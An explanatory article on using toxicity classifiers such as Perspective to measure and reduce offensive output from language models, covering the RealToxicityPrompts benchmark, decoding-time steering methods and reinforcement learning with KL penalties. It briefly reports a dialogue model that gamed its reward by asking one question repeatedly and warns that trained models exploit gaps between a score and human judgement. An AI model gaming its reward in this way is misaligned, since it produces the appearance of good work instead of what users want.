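# Toxicity classifiers as rewards for language models, and their side effects

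## What is a toxicity classifier, and how did it come to train language models?

A toxicity classifier is a program that estimates, as a number between 0 and 1, how likely readers are to find a text rude or offensive. News sites and forums use such programs to help moderate comments. The best known is the Perspective API, a free online service from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. From about 2019, researchers also applied these classifiers to language models, the systems behind chatbots and autocomplete. They used them to measure how offensive the models' output was and to make it less so, which is called detoxification. Detoxification lowers the score, but it has side effects. For example, *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) reported that detoxified models became worse at continuing text in African-American English.

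### Why language models produce insults

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. After "The food at the restaurant was", a model might give "good" a probability of 12%, "terrible" 3% and a swearword 0.1%. Most software excludes the least likely tokens before drawing. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), the study that gave this field its usual benchmark, drew only from the most likely tokens that together made up 90% of the probability.

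Training sets these probabilities by adjusting the model to make each token that actually came next in a large body of text more probable. This objective treats toxic text the same as any other text, and the collections used for training are too big to filter carefully. OpenAI trained GPT-2, its 2019 model, on 40 gigabytes of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Gehman and colleagues ran Perspective on this material and found that 4.3% of its roughly 8 million documents scored 0.5 or more, even though OpenAI had already blocked some offensive Reddit forums. At least 40,000 of the documents had also appeared on r/The_Donald, a forum that Reddit quarantined.

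So a model can produce offensive text without provocation. Gehman and colleagues had five models write without a prompt, and each could be expected to produce a text scoring above 0.5 within 100 attempts. Most passed 0.9 within 1,000. Mild prompts could also lead to toxic text, and some of the worst contained a quotation mark or broke off after "full of". Presumably the models had learned that otherwise civil web pages sometimes print insults in quotations. *GLaM* (2021), which describes a large Google language model, found that the toxicity of the model's continuations closely followed that of the prompt, but that even after low-toxicity prompts, at least one continuation was very likely to score as toxic.

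### From votes to a score

Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and would probably make someone leave the conversation. Because this definition depends on a comment's effect on other people and doesn't list banned words or topics, a programmer cannot simply write it as a rule. Jigsaw instead collects examples and has people label them.

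The largest public collection of such examples is Civil Comments, named after a commenting plug-in for news sites that shut down in 2017 and left an open archive. The comments date from 2015 to 2017 and come from about 50 English-language sites, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "civil_comments"*. Jigsaw then had paid crowdworkers label each comment "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic", as Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) describe in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*. The labelled collection has 1,804,875 comments, 8% of them toxic. For about 450,000 comments, the workers also recorded which genders, religions, ethnic groups and other identities the text mentioned, which later made the collection useful for finding bias. Up to ten people, and sometimes more, labelled each comment, according to *Misclassification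 in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023). An older collection, listed in Jigsaw's *Research*, holds about 160,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, rated by 5,000 crowdworkers.

The votes on a comment become a fraction. Perspective's documentation, which ModsysML's *Google* reproduces for users of another software tool, gives the example of ten raters of whom six call a comment toxic: the comment's label is 0.6. A neural network then learns to predict the label from the text. In the version of Perspective that Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, describe, training minimises a quantity called cross-entropy. For one comment with label y and prediction p it is

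L(p) = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)],

which is smallest when p equals y. If the label is 0.6, the best possible prediction is 0.6. The classifier therefore aims at the share of raters who would object.

That share doesn't measure severity. To use illustrative numbers, a plain "you're an idiot" might score 0.95 because nearly every rater would call it toxic, while a politely worded threat that splits the raters scores 0.5, although most people would rather receive the insult. Perspective has a separate score for "Severe Toxicity", but detoxification research mostly uses the plain one. A method that lowers the plain score moves a model towards text that fewer raters would object to, which is usually, but not always, milder.

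The score is a learned norm in the sense that the network generalises from many individual judgements about what is acceptable in a discussion, rather than applying a rule written by someone at Jigsaw. Those judgements come mostly from crowdworkers rating comments on news sites and Wikipedia, with English heavily over-represented. The raters also disagree a lot. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), 85% of comments drew some form of disagreement from the participants, whose ratings were affected by personal experience of harassment, among other things. Averaging hides this disagreement, so a score of 0.5 can mean that everybody finds a comment borderline or that half the public finds it vile and the other half finds it harmless. The classifier is also prone to errors of its own, such as giving high scores to harmless sentences that contain the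 word "gay" or use African-American English.

The raters also judged comments written by people, whereas detoxification experiments score text generated by models. Gehman and colleagues checked how much this matters on a small scale by rating 100 web documents and 100 GPT-2 outputs themselves. Their judgements agreed with Perspective on 88% of the web documents and 80% of the GPT-2 outputs, and the correlation fell from 0.83 to 0.65. That agreement is decent for a moderation aid but more worrying for a training signal, because a model trained against the score will exploit cases where the score and human judgement differ.

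### RealToxicityPrompts and its two measures

RealToxicityPrompts gives researchers a shared set of prompts and a shared scoring method, which they need to compare models. Gehman and colleagues took sentences from an open copy of GPT-2's training text and scored them with Perspective. They kept 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the toxicity scale, about 100,000 in all, and used the first half of each sentence as a prompt. A model writes 25 continuations of each prompt, each up to 20 tokens long, and Perspective scores them.

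Suppose a model generates 25 continuations for each of four prompts, and the most toxic continuation for each prompt scores 0.82, 0.31, 0.55 and 0.40. The *expected maximum toxicity* is the average of these four scores, (0.82 + 0.31 + 0.55 + 0.40) / 4 = 0.52. The *toxicity probability* is the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or above, which here is two of four, or 0.50. Both measures depend only on the most toxic continuation for each prompt.

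These are GPT-3's results on the non-toxic prompts, which score below 0.5. The table gives Gehman and colleagues' results for all the models they tested. CTRL is a 2019 model that takes a code for the kind of text to write, and CTRL-Wiki is the same model with the code for Wikipedia.

| Model | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts |
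|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| GPT-2 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| GPT-3 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| CTRL | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| CTRL-Wiki | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.82 |

GPT-2's toxicity probability of 0.48 means that for about half the prompts, at least one of 25 continuations was toxic, not that half of all continuations were. If every prompt carried the same risk, a 2.6% chance per continuation would be enough to produce that figure, since 1 − (1 − 0.026)^25 is about 0.48. The true average is somewhat higher because the risk is concentrated in certain prompts. For a product with millions of users, the worst of 25 continuations may well be the right thing to measure.

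The "non-toxic" prompts are also harder than a random sample of polite web text would be. Half of the original sentences scored 0.5 or more, but only 21,744 of the prompts do, because the offensive part is usually in one half of the sentence. At least a third of the 77,272 non-toxic prompts are therefore the openings of sentences that a human writer finished offensively. This makes figures from the benchmark a poor guide to how often a model produces toxic text in ordinary use, but they are much better suited to comparing models.

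### Perplexity and the two varieties of English

A model that wrote nothing but "the the the" would do very well on both measures. Researchers therefore also check whether a detoxified model still predicts ordinary text, and the usual yardstick is perplexity, which expresses how surprised a model is by a text. For a text of N tokens it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token just before reading it. If a three-token text gets probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, the perplexity is about 4.6: on average the model was as uncertain as if it had to choose among 4.6 equally likely tokens. Lower is better. Perplexity depends on the text as much as on the model, so a detoxified model can keep a good value on one kind of writing and lose it on another.

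Most tests for such uneven damage compare two varieties of English. Many Black Americans speak and write African-American English (AAE), which has its own regular grammar. For example, "she be working" means that she works habitually. White-Aligned English (WAE) is the English typical of White Americans in similar settings. It is called "aligned" because researchers generally infer the variety from the words of a text, without knowing who wrote it.

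### From moderation tool to reward

Using a toxicity score as a training signal seems to have started with chatbots. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog*, Saleh, Jaques and colleagues (2019) let a dialogue model trained on 109,000 Reddit conversations talk to a fixed copy of itself. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, which makes a model's choices more probable when a high reward follows them. They tried five rewards: positive sentiment, asking questions, avoiding repetition, staying close to what the other side had said, and avoiding toxicity. For the last, they trained a simple classifier on the 160,000 Wikipedia comments and used its toxicity probability as a negative reward. In their own test, the original model used a swearword in 1.5% of its replies to 10,000 messages, and training against the classifier cut that rate by more than two thirds.

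The same experiments include an early case of a model exploiting a different reward. Rewarded for asking questions, the model trained with the simpler of two methods learned to ask one question over and over. It earned a higher reward than any other model, but people who chatted with it gave it the lowest ratings in the study. Saleh and colleagues considered toxicity harder to exploit, and they also combined all five rewards to make exploitation less likely. With the combined reward, the model trained with the more elaborate method scored 14.49 out of a possible 28 in human ratings, compared with 14.27 for the model before reinforcement learning and 13.84 for the one trained with the simpler method. The gain is tiny, but it suggests that the less toxic model had not become obviously worse to talk to. A year later, *Human-centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reused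 the toxicity classifier as one of several rewards, this time learning from recorded conversations.

RealToxicityPrompts then shifted attention to general-purpose language models. Gehman and colleagues tested several ways of detoxifying GPT-2, including further training on non-toxic text and a method called PPLM, which uses a classifier to steer the model as it writes. Every method reduced toxicity without eliminating it. Over the next two years, other groups developed more methods that act while the model writes. By 2022, researchers were again using reinforcement learning, this time on pretrained models such as GPT-2 and with Perspective's own score as the reward.

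Saleh and colleagues' work was an early use of a learned social norm as a reward, but it is harder to call it large-scale. They believed they were the first to propose reinforcement learning against toxicity in open-ended dialogue, though others had already used sentiment scores as rewards. Their models were small even for 2019, and 100 crowdworkers did the rating. The classifier, Perspective, was used on a large scale elsewhere, almost two billion times a day according to Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI*, though Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets December 31, 2026 as the service's last day. Researchers used it mainly for measurement. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) sorted 223 papers that used it and counted 83 that treated it as a baseline to beat, 61 that evaluated language models with it, 50 that measured online discussion and 29 that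 filtered training data. Use as a reward is not one of the categories. Some reward papers may be under the other headings, so the count cannot show that the practice was rare, but it also gives no evidence of widespread use.

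## How does a classifier steer a model while it writes?

A toxicity classifier can make a language model's output less offensive without retraining the model. In classifier-guided decoding, the classifier's score influences which tokens the software picks or which finished text it shows to the user. The operator can adjust this influence or switch it off. The main drawback is extra computation, which ranges from a few per cent to more than 200 times the original amount.

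### Output filtering

The simplest method is to generate K complete continuations, score each with the classifier and keep the least toxic. If a fraction q of the model's continuations is toxic and the classifier makes no mistakes, the chance that all K are toxic is q^K. With four continuations, that chance is 0.8% when q = 0.3 but 66% when q = 0.9, and in the second case it takes 44 continuations to get below 1%. This method can only select from what the model already generates, so it works badly when acceptable continuations are rare.

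Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, measured this effect for topic and sentiment. They drew several texts from GPT-2 and kept the one that best matched the target. This raised the share of texts on the right topic only from 11.1% to 15.8%, but it raised the share with the right sentiment from 19.3% to 41.5%, because GPT-2 often produces a positive or negative sentence by chance. Toxicity is probably more like sentiment, since most prompts have many harmless continuations.

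Filtering multiplies the compute needed for generation by K, and it discards a whole text because of one bad word. Most of the methods below instead intervene at each token, before an insult appears.

### PPLM: gradients that change the hidden states

While a language model reads a text, it computes long lists of numbers for every token, called hidden states, and stores some of them for predicting what comes next. The Plug and Play Language Model (PPLM), which Dathathri and colleagues developed mostly at Uber, changes these stored numbers before the model picks each new token:

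1. The model computes its next-token probabilities as usual.
2. A small classifier reads the hidden states and estimates the probability that the text is non-toxic.
3. The software computes the gradient, which gives, for each stored number, the direction and relative size of the change that would raise this probability fastest. It moves all the stored numbers a little that way.
4. After 3 to 10 such moves, the model recomputes its next-token probabilities from the altered numbers, and the software draws a token.

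If H is the stored history, ΔH the change to it and a the desired attribute (here, "non-toxic"), each move is

ΔH ← ΔH + α × ∇ log p(a | H + ΔH) / ‖∇ log p(a | H + ΔH)‖^γ,

where α is the step size and γ controls how far the rule evens out large and small gradients. The classifier can be tiny. Dathathri and colleagues used a single layer with roughly a thousand parameters, while the GPT-2 that it steered had 345 million.

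These moves alone soon lead to unrealistic text that satisfies the classifier. PPLM adds a KL penalty to the gradient to keep the altered next-token probabilities close to the original ones. It also draws each token from a mixture of the two sets of probabilities, with most of the weight on the altered set.

For detoxification, Dathathri and colleagues trained the classifier on Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments. They prompted the model with adversarial triggers, which are strings of text that other researchers had optimised to make GPT-2 write racist output. The share of toxic texts fell from 63.6% to 4.6%. The results were less clear when the prompt was only a group's name. Toxicity fell from 10% to 6% for "Asians" and from 12% to 4% for "Jews", but rose from 8% to 10% for "Blacks".

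*DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) later tested PPLM on 1,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and found an expected maximum toxicity of 0.520, compared with 0.527 for unsteered GPT-2. PPLM may have made the typical continuation less toxic, which that measure does not capture. Even so, the measured improvement is small for the computation required, since each move takes a forward and backward pass through the whole language model. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) timed GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, at 0.060 seconds per token on its own and 3.116 seconds with PPLM at ten moves per token. At that rate, a text of 256 tokens takes about 13 minutes instead of 15 seconds.

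### GeDi: Bayes' rule

An ordinary classifier is slow at judging candidate tokens because it has to read the text once for each candidate, and GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. Krause and colleagues at Salesforce avoided this by using a second, smaller language model as the classifier. They trained a GPT-2 with 345 million parameters on toxic and non-toxic comments, each preceded by a code for its class. The result is a class-conditional language model, which predicts the words of toxic or non-toxic comments depending on the code it is given.

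At each step, the guide processes the text once with each code. This gives two probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. A token that is much more probable after the non-toxic code is evidence that the text is non-toxic, and Bayes' rule turns this evidence into a probability:

P(non-toxic | text) = P(non-toxic) × P(text | non-toxic) / [P(non-toxic) × P(text | non-toxic) + P(toxic) × P(text | toxic)].

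Here "text" means everything so far plus the candidate token. In practice, Krause and colleagues also adjusted for length, so that a long text does not make the guide overconfident. Comparing the two classes also helps by cancelling out features that both share. For example, both halves of the training data are internet comments, so the guide doesn't push the model towards writing internet comments.

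GeDi then multiplies the large model's probability for each token by the guide's probability to the power ω, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

new P(token) ∝ P(token) × P(non-toxic | text)^ω.

Suppose only two words can follow "My brother is an", and the large model gives "engineer" a probability of 0.6 and "idiot" 0.4. The guide gives "engineer" a probability of 0.09 after the non-toxic code and 0.01 after the toxic one. If the two classes are equally likely beforehand and the earlier words carry no evidence, the probability that the text is non-toxic with "engineer" is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.01) = 0.9. For "idiot", the guide gives 0.03 and 0.07, so the probability is 0.3.

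| | "engineer" | "idiot" |
|---|---|---|
| Large model's probability | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Probability of non-toxic text | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Product at ω = 1 | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| New probability at ω = 1 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Product at ω = 4 | 0.394 | 0.003 |
| New probability at ω = 4 | 0.992 | 0.008 |

Krause and colleagues set ω to 30, so even small differences in the guide's scores are decisive. If the guide gave "idiot" 0.8 instead of 0.3, its new probability would still be only about 0.02. A slight bias in the guide against a harmless word can therefore almost stop the model from using it, which matters for African-American English. GeDi also has a filter that deletes low-scoring tokens. It keeps every token above a threshold, plus enough of the best-scoring ones to make up at least 20% of the new probability.

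Krause and colleagues' first detoxification guide sometimes made texts break off mid-sentence. They suspected that the guide couldn't rate a text as harmless with high confidence until it had ended, and so favored ending it early. They fixed this by giving the guide a prior assumption that text is non-toxic.

In a test of GeDi, each model continued opening fragments of toxic comments, chosen because the fragments were not clearly toxic themselves. People rated 100 texts per model from 1 (non-toxic) to 3 (toxic). GPT-2 XL averaged 1.45, and GeDi averaged 1.17 or 1.13, depending on how the guide was trained, with no loss in the ratings for linguistic quality. Measured from the lowest possible rating of 1, GeDi reduced toxicity by 62% or 71%. It took 0.095 seconds per token, 58% slower than GPT-2 XL alone but 33 times faster than PPLM.

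### DExperts: adding and subtracting models

Language models first give each token a raw score, called a logit. A function called softmax then exponentiates the logits and rescales them into probabilities, so adding to a token's logit multiplies its probability. DExperts uses this to combine three models: the one that it steers, an "expert" that Liu and colleagues trained on non-toxic comments and an "anti-expert" that they trained on toxic ones. If their logits for the next token are z, z⁺ and z⁻, the new probabilities are

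softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻)),

which is the same as multiplying each original probability P by (P⁺/P⁻)^α and rescaling. Liu and colleagues used α = 2. With the numbers from the GeDi example, the ratio P⁺/P⁻ is 9 for "engineer" and 0.43 for "idiot", and the new probabilities are 0.998 and 0.002.

DExperts and GeDi use similar information in different ways. GeDi's multiplier cannot exceed 1, so it hardly distinguishes between words that are all fairly safe. The ratio in DExperts has no upper limit and can strongly promote a word that the expert favours. To stop this from producing bizarre text, Liu and colleagues allowed only the tokens that made up the top 90% of the original model's probability. GeDi also scores the whole text so far, while DExperts compares the two models' predictions for the next token alone.

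In the DExperts paper's test on 10,000 non-toxic prompts, the method reduced GPT-2 Large's expected maximum toxicity from 0.527 to 0.314 and its toxicity probability from 0.520 to 0.128. GeDi reached 0.363 and 0.217. The non-toxic expert on its own scored 0.485 and 0.464, hardly better than GPT-2, even though no rater had called any of its training comments toxic. Most of the benefit must therefore come from the contrast with the anti-expert. An anti-expert alone, with GPT-2 in place of the expert, reached 0.352 and 0.191.

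The method also needs little data. With experts trained on samples of about 650 comments, which took three minutes, it performed about as well as GeDi. It uses only the steered model's output probabilities, so it can work on a model that its user cannot download. Liu and colleagues applied it to a small version of GPT-3 through OpenAI's paid service, which returned only the 100 most likely tokens at each step. Expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.525 to 0.293.

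Human raters saw a smaller difference. When they compared single continuations, they judged DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 only 10% more often than the reverse. Most of GPT-2's continuations of non-toxic prompts are harmless, so the raters probably saw no difference in toxicity in many of the pairs.

### Reward-augmented decoding

GeDi and DExperts use language models as classifiers. Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, returned to an ordinary scoring model, which they called a reward model, and made it fast enough to use at every token. Their method, RAD, takes the k most likely next tokens (20 or 50 in their experiments), attaches each to the text so far and has the reward model score the result. With z for the logits, ρ for the rewards and β for the strength, the new probabilities are

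softmax(z + βρ).

This multiplies each token's probability by e^(βρ), the same form as in the theory of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Only differences between rewards affect the result. In the "engineer" and "idiot" example, with rewards of 0.9 and 0.3, a β of 10 reduces the probability of "idiot" from 0.4 to about 0.002.

Two design choices make this practical. The reward model reads only from left to right, so it can reuse its stored computations for the earlier text and process just the new token for each candidate. It can also judge unfinished text, because Deng and Raffel trained it on 2 million comments to predict the full comment's toxicity label from every beginning of the comment, with more weight on longer beginnings.

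With k = 20, a β of 50 gave GPT-2 Large an expected maximum toxicity of 0.183 and a toxicity probability of 0.014. Raising β to 300 lowered these to 0.099 and 0.001 but made the text somewhat less fluent. These figures can't be compared with those Liu and colleagues published two years earlier, because Jigsaw had since updated Perspective. Deng and Raffel therefore rescored the older methods' outputs in May and June 2023. The table shows their results alongside the original scores and the times Liu and colleagues measured for a continuation of up to 20 tokens. Each pair of scores gives expected maximum toxicity, then toxicity probability.

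| Method on GPT-2 Large | Scores published in 2021 | Scores from 2023 | Seconds per continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.527 / 0.520 | 0.384 / 0.257 | 0.094 |
| PPLM | 0.520 / 0.518 | 0.376 / 0.240 | 25.39 |
| GeDi | 0.363 / 0.217 | 0.242 / 0.055 | 0.276 |
| DExperts (large experts) | 0.314 / 0.128 | 0.201 / 0.021 | 0.334 |
| RAD (k = 20, β = 50) | – | 0.183 / 0.014 | – |

Unsteered GPT-2's toxicity probability was half as high under the new version of Perspective. The methods kept the same ranking, so comparisons within a column are still informative, but comparisons across columns would overstate RAD's improvement, because part of it came from Jigsaw's update to Perspective.

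Deng and Raffel estimated how many calculations RAD requires. With a small GPT-2 as the reward model, RAD needs 3.4 times as many as GPT-2 Large alone, compared with 1.9 times for GeDi and 3.0 times for DExperts. On LLaMA 65B, a Meta model with 65 billion parameters, the same reward model adds only 3%, because the main model is much larger and the reward model is no bigger. (They estimated four times for PPLM on either model, far below the measured times, because they counted one gradient step per token and the other groups used ten.) However, RAD reduced toxicity less on LLaMA. At β = 100, expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.337 to 0.232 on LLaMA 65B and from 0.384 to 0.148 on GPT-2 Large. Deng and Raffel suspected that the reward model gave distorted scores because GPT-2 and LLaMA split text into tokens differently.

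RAD still has to run the reward model on every candidate. Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens (2024), in *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation*, reduced this to a single call per token. Their reward model summarises the text so far as a list of d numbers, h. It then computes a baseline score for the text and a correction for each possible next token v:

reward(v) = ⟨h, w⟩ + ⟨h, W e(v)⟩.

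Here e(v) is a fixed list of numbers that represents the token, w and W are learned, and the angle brackets mean to multiply two lists entry by entry and add the results. Once h is known, scoring the whole vocabulary takes very little computation.

This formula is less flexible than the original RAD. If all the rewards are written in a table, with a row for every possible text and a column for every token, the formula can only produce tables of rank d or less, meaning that every row is a mixture of at most d basic patterns. Troshin and colleagues give an example that could exceed this limit, a rule that allows some combinations of first name and surname and blocks others. But they found that the table the original RAD learned for toxicity already had a rank below d, so RAD wasn't using its extra flexibility. When they trained the low-rank model to imitate RAD, it closely matched RAD's balance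 of toxicity and fluency on GPT-2 and two LLaMA 2 models. Training it directly on the human labels gave slightly less fluent text.

### Recent test-time methods

More recent research has tried to do without the separate guide. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) reviews several such methods and proposes a new one.

Some methods change the model's internal activity, as PPLM does, but find the direction of the change without gradients. Toxification Reversal (2023) and DeStein (2024) compare the model's internal activity after toxic and non-toxic prefixes, and shift it in the non-toxic direction during generation. SASA (2025) replaces RAD's external reward model with a boundary between toxic and non-toxic text in the steered model's own hidden states. It raises or lowers each token's probability according to which side of the boundary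 the text would fall on with that token, and how far from it. Another group of methods uses the language model itself, instead of a classifier, to recognize toxic text. Self-Debiasing (2021) describes the unwanted kind of text in a prompt template and lowers the probability of tokens that the description makes more likely. Saglam and Kalogerias place DSCD (2025) in the same group.

Their own method, TIDE, changes the prompt. A language model converts each token of the prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before doing anything else. TIDE adds small random changes to these embeddings, lets the model write a continuation for each changed version and has a toxicity classifier score the results. If X is the matrix of embeddings, Φ(X) the toxicity of the resulting continuation, U₁ to U_N the random changes and μ their size, then

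g = (1/N) × Σ [(Φ(X + μUᵢ) − Φ(X)) / μ] × Uᵢ

estimates the direction in which toxicity rises fastest. TIDE takes a step the other way, checks that the embeddings have not moved too far from the original and repeats the process until the continuation scores below 0.5. The changes are so small that the nearest tokens to the new embeddings are still those of the original prompt.

TIDE replaces the trained guide and the gradient with trial and error. Despite the paper's title, it still needs a trained classifier to compute Φ. The main experiments used Perspective for this and for the final scoring.

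The table shows results for GPT-2 Large on 1,199 especially difficult prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with three continuations per prompt instead of the usual 25.

| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.591 | 0.639 |
| SASA (β = 100) | 0.579 | 0.621 |
| DExperts | 0.527 | 0.562 |
| Toxification Reversal | 0.334 | 0.321 |
| GeDi | 0.297 | 0.250 |
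| RAD (β = 100) | 0.134 | 0.046 |
| DeStein | 0.116 | 0.062 |
| TIDE | 0.156 | 0.003 |

TIDE's toxicity probability is less impressive than it looks, because TIDE searches until Perspective scores the text below 0.5, and the measure counts scores above 0.5. Expected maximum toxicity is a fairer comparison. RAD and DeStein do better on it, although their text is less fluent. When RAD is set to be about as fluent as TIDE, it scores 0.209. Saglam and Kalogerias repeated the evaluation with a different classifier, Detoxify, and TIDE still did better than the other methods at similar fluency.

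The poor results for SASA and DExperts probably have to do with temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses tokens. Liu and colleagues had used a temperature of 1, but Saglam and Kalogerias used 0.1, at which a model nearly always picks its most likely token. Saglam and Kalogerias found that SASA's adjustments are too weak to change the outcome when one token has almost all the probability. DExperts may do poorly for a related reason. It only considers tokens within the top 90% of probability, which at low temperature can be a single token, whereas RAD always has k candidates to choose from.

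TIDE resembles output filtering, since both use the classifier to score finished continuations and try again if the score is too high. Saglam and Kalogerias tested six earlier methods but not a plain filter with the same number of attempts, which would be a natural comparison. The filter might do badly at a temperature of 0.1, where repeated attempts are almost identical, and much better at 1. TIDE needed about three rounds per prompt on GPT-2, and each round requires N + 1 continuations (17 for Llama 3.1-8B, a newer Meta model). Even with these running in parallel, it took up to 9 seconds, compared with about 1 second for RAD.

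## How does reinforcement learning against a toxicity score work?

Reinforcement learning moves the extra computation for detoxification from generation to training. A classifier scores texts that the model writes, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to make the less toxic ones more probable. The finished model runs at its normal speed and no longer needs the classifier. However, unlike DExperts, the method requires access to the model's parameters, and the operator usually can't adjust the strength of the detoxification after training.

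### The training loop

Each round of training has four steps:

1. The software picks a batch of prompts, for example from RealToxicityPrompts.
2. The model writes a continuation of each prompt.
3. The classifier scores the continuations, and the software turns each score into a reward, such as 1 minus the toxicity score.
4. The software changes the parameters so that continuations with a better reward than expected become more probable and the others less probable.

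The fourth step is difficult. Ordinary training works out how a tiny change in each parameter would change the error. Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022) point out in *Quark* that a toxicity detector doesn't allow this, because it scores finished texts and gives no feedback on single tokens. A tiny change in a word's probability usually leaves the sampled text, and therefore its score, unchanged. Perspective also runs on Google's servers and returns only a number.

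Policy-gradient methods get around this. They work out which change in the parameters would make a sampled text more probable, and multiply that change by how good the text turned out to be:

update direction = average of A × ∇ log π(y | x).

Here π(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to continuation y given prompt x, and A is the advantage, the reward minus a baseline. If the baseline is 0.7, a continuation with a reward of 0.95 has an advantage of 0.25, so its tokens become more probable. A continuation with a reward of 0.2 has an advantage of −0.5, so its tokens become less probable.

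Every token in a continuation gets the same advantage. If "a brilliant engineer and a total idiot" gets a low reward, the update makes "brilliant" less probable along with "idiot". This mostly evens out over thousands of samples, because "brilliant" also appears in many texts with high rewards, but it slows learning.

### The KL penalty

The reward measures only toxicity, so a model that answered every prompt with "Thank you" would score very well. A better classifier wouldn't solve this. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, observe that even if the reward perfectly captures what people want, a model that only maximises expected reward ends up giving all its probability to the text with the highest reward, or to several texts if they tie.

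Researchers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, π₀:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π, π₀).

E is the average over texts that the trained model writes. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over the same texts, measured in units called nats. If the trained model typically gives its own texts ten times the probability that the original model gave them, the divergence is about 2.3 nats. The objective subtracts β from the expected reward for each nat. At β = 0.1, moving one nat further from the original model improves the objective only if it raises the expected reward by more than 0.1.

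Detoxification research took this penalty from *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), in which Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write in a given style and to summarise. They subtracted β log(π / π₀) from each text's reward. In the usual implementation, described in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the model receives the reward at the end of the text and a share of the penalty at each token.

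Ziegler and colleagues give three reasons for the penalty: it keeps the output varied, keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward is valid, and encourages coherence and relevance, which their raters weren't asked to judge. All three apply to toxicity. A classifier trained on human comments may give meaningless scores to very strange text, and it isn't trained to penalise irrelevant answers.

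Choosing β in advance is difficult, because two runs with the same β can end up at very different distances from the original. Ziegler and colleagues therefore sometimes set a target divergence and let β adjust itself:

e = KL(π, π₀) / target − 1, limited to the range from −0.2 to 0.2
β ← β × (1 + 0.1 × e).

β rises by up to 2% per update if the model has moved too far, and falls if it has stayed too close.

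### PPO: limiting each update

Most of the studies below use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a general algorithm. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) tested it on simulated robots and Atari games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO addresses a problem with using the same batch of texts for several updates. Reusing a batch is useful because generating and scoring texts takes a lot of computation. But after the first update the batch comes from an outdated model, and further updates on it can change the model so much that performance collapses.

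PPO compares each token's new probability with its probability when the model wrote the batch. If ρ is the ratio of the two, PPO maximises the average of

min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A),

where "clip" means that any value outside the range is replaced by the nearest limit. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a token had a probability of 0.10. If it belongs to a good text, raising its probability to 0.12 improves the objective, but going further gains nothing until the next batch. If it belongs to a bad text, the limit is 0.08. The minimum matters when an update has gone the wrong way. If the probability of the good token has fallen to 0.05, the formula uses the unclipped value, so there is still an incentive to correct the mistake.

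Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the algorithm on seven robotics tasks, scaling the scores so that the untrained starting point got 0 and the best result got 1. The version that used clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. The version without any limit averaged −0.39, which is worse than no training.

Clipping limits how far the model moves from its previous version, but many small steps can still take it far from the original. The KL penalty limits that total distance, so clipping doesn't replace it.

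### What the training aims for

The KL-penalised objective has an exact solution, which also explains how this kind of training relates to classifier-guided decoding. For a single prompt, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) × [r(y) − β log(π(y) / π₀(y))].

The reward r(y) is the same as β log e^(r(y)/β), so both terms fit into one logarithm:

J(π) = −β × Σ π(y) log[π(y) / (π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β))].

Now let Z be the sum of π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) over all texts, and define a new distribution

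π*(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z.

Substituting this gives

J(π) = β log Z − β × KL(π, π*).

The first term doesn't depend on the trained model. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only if π equals π*. So π* is the best possible model. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a similar short proof and notes that the result was already known in research that treats control as statistical inference.

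The ideal detoxified model multiplies each text's original probability by e^(reward/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. In the "engineer" and "idiot" example, with the same rewards of 0.9 and 0.3, a β of 0.5 lowers the probability of "idiot" from 0.4 to 0.17. A β of 0.1 has the same effect as reward-augmented decoding at a strength of 10, because that method's strength, also written β, corresponds to 1/β here.

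Two texts with the same reward keep their original probabilities relative to each other. Ideally, then, this kind of training would only shift probability between texts that the classifier scores differently, without making the model's harmless output less varied.

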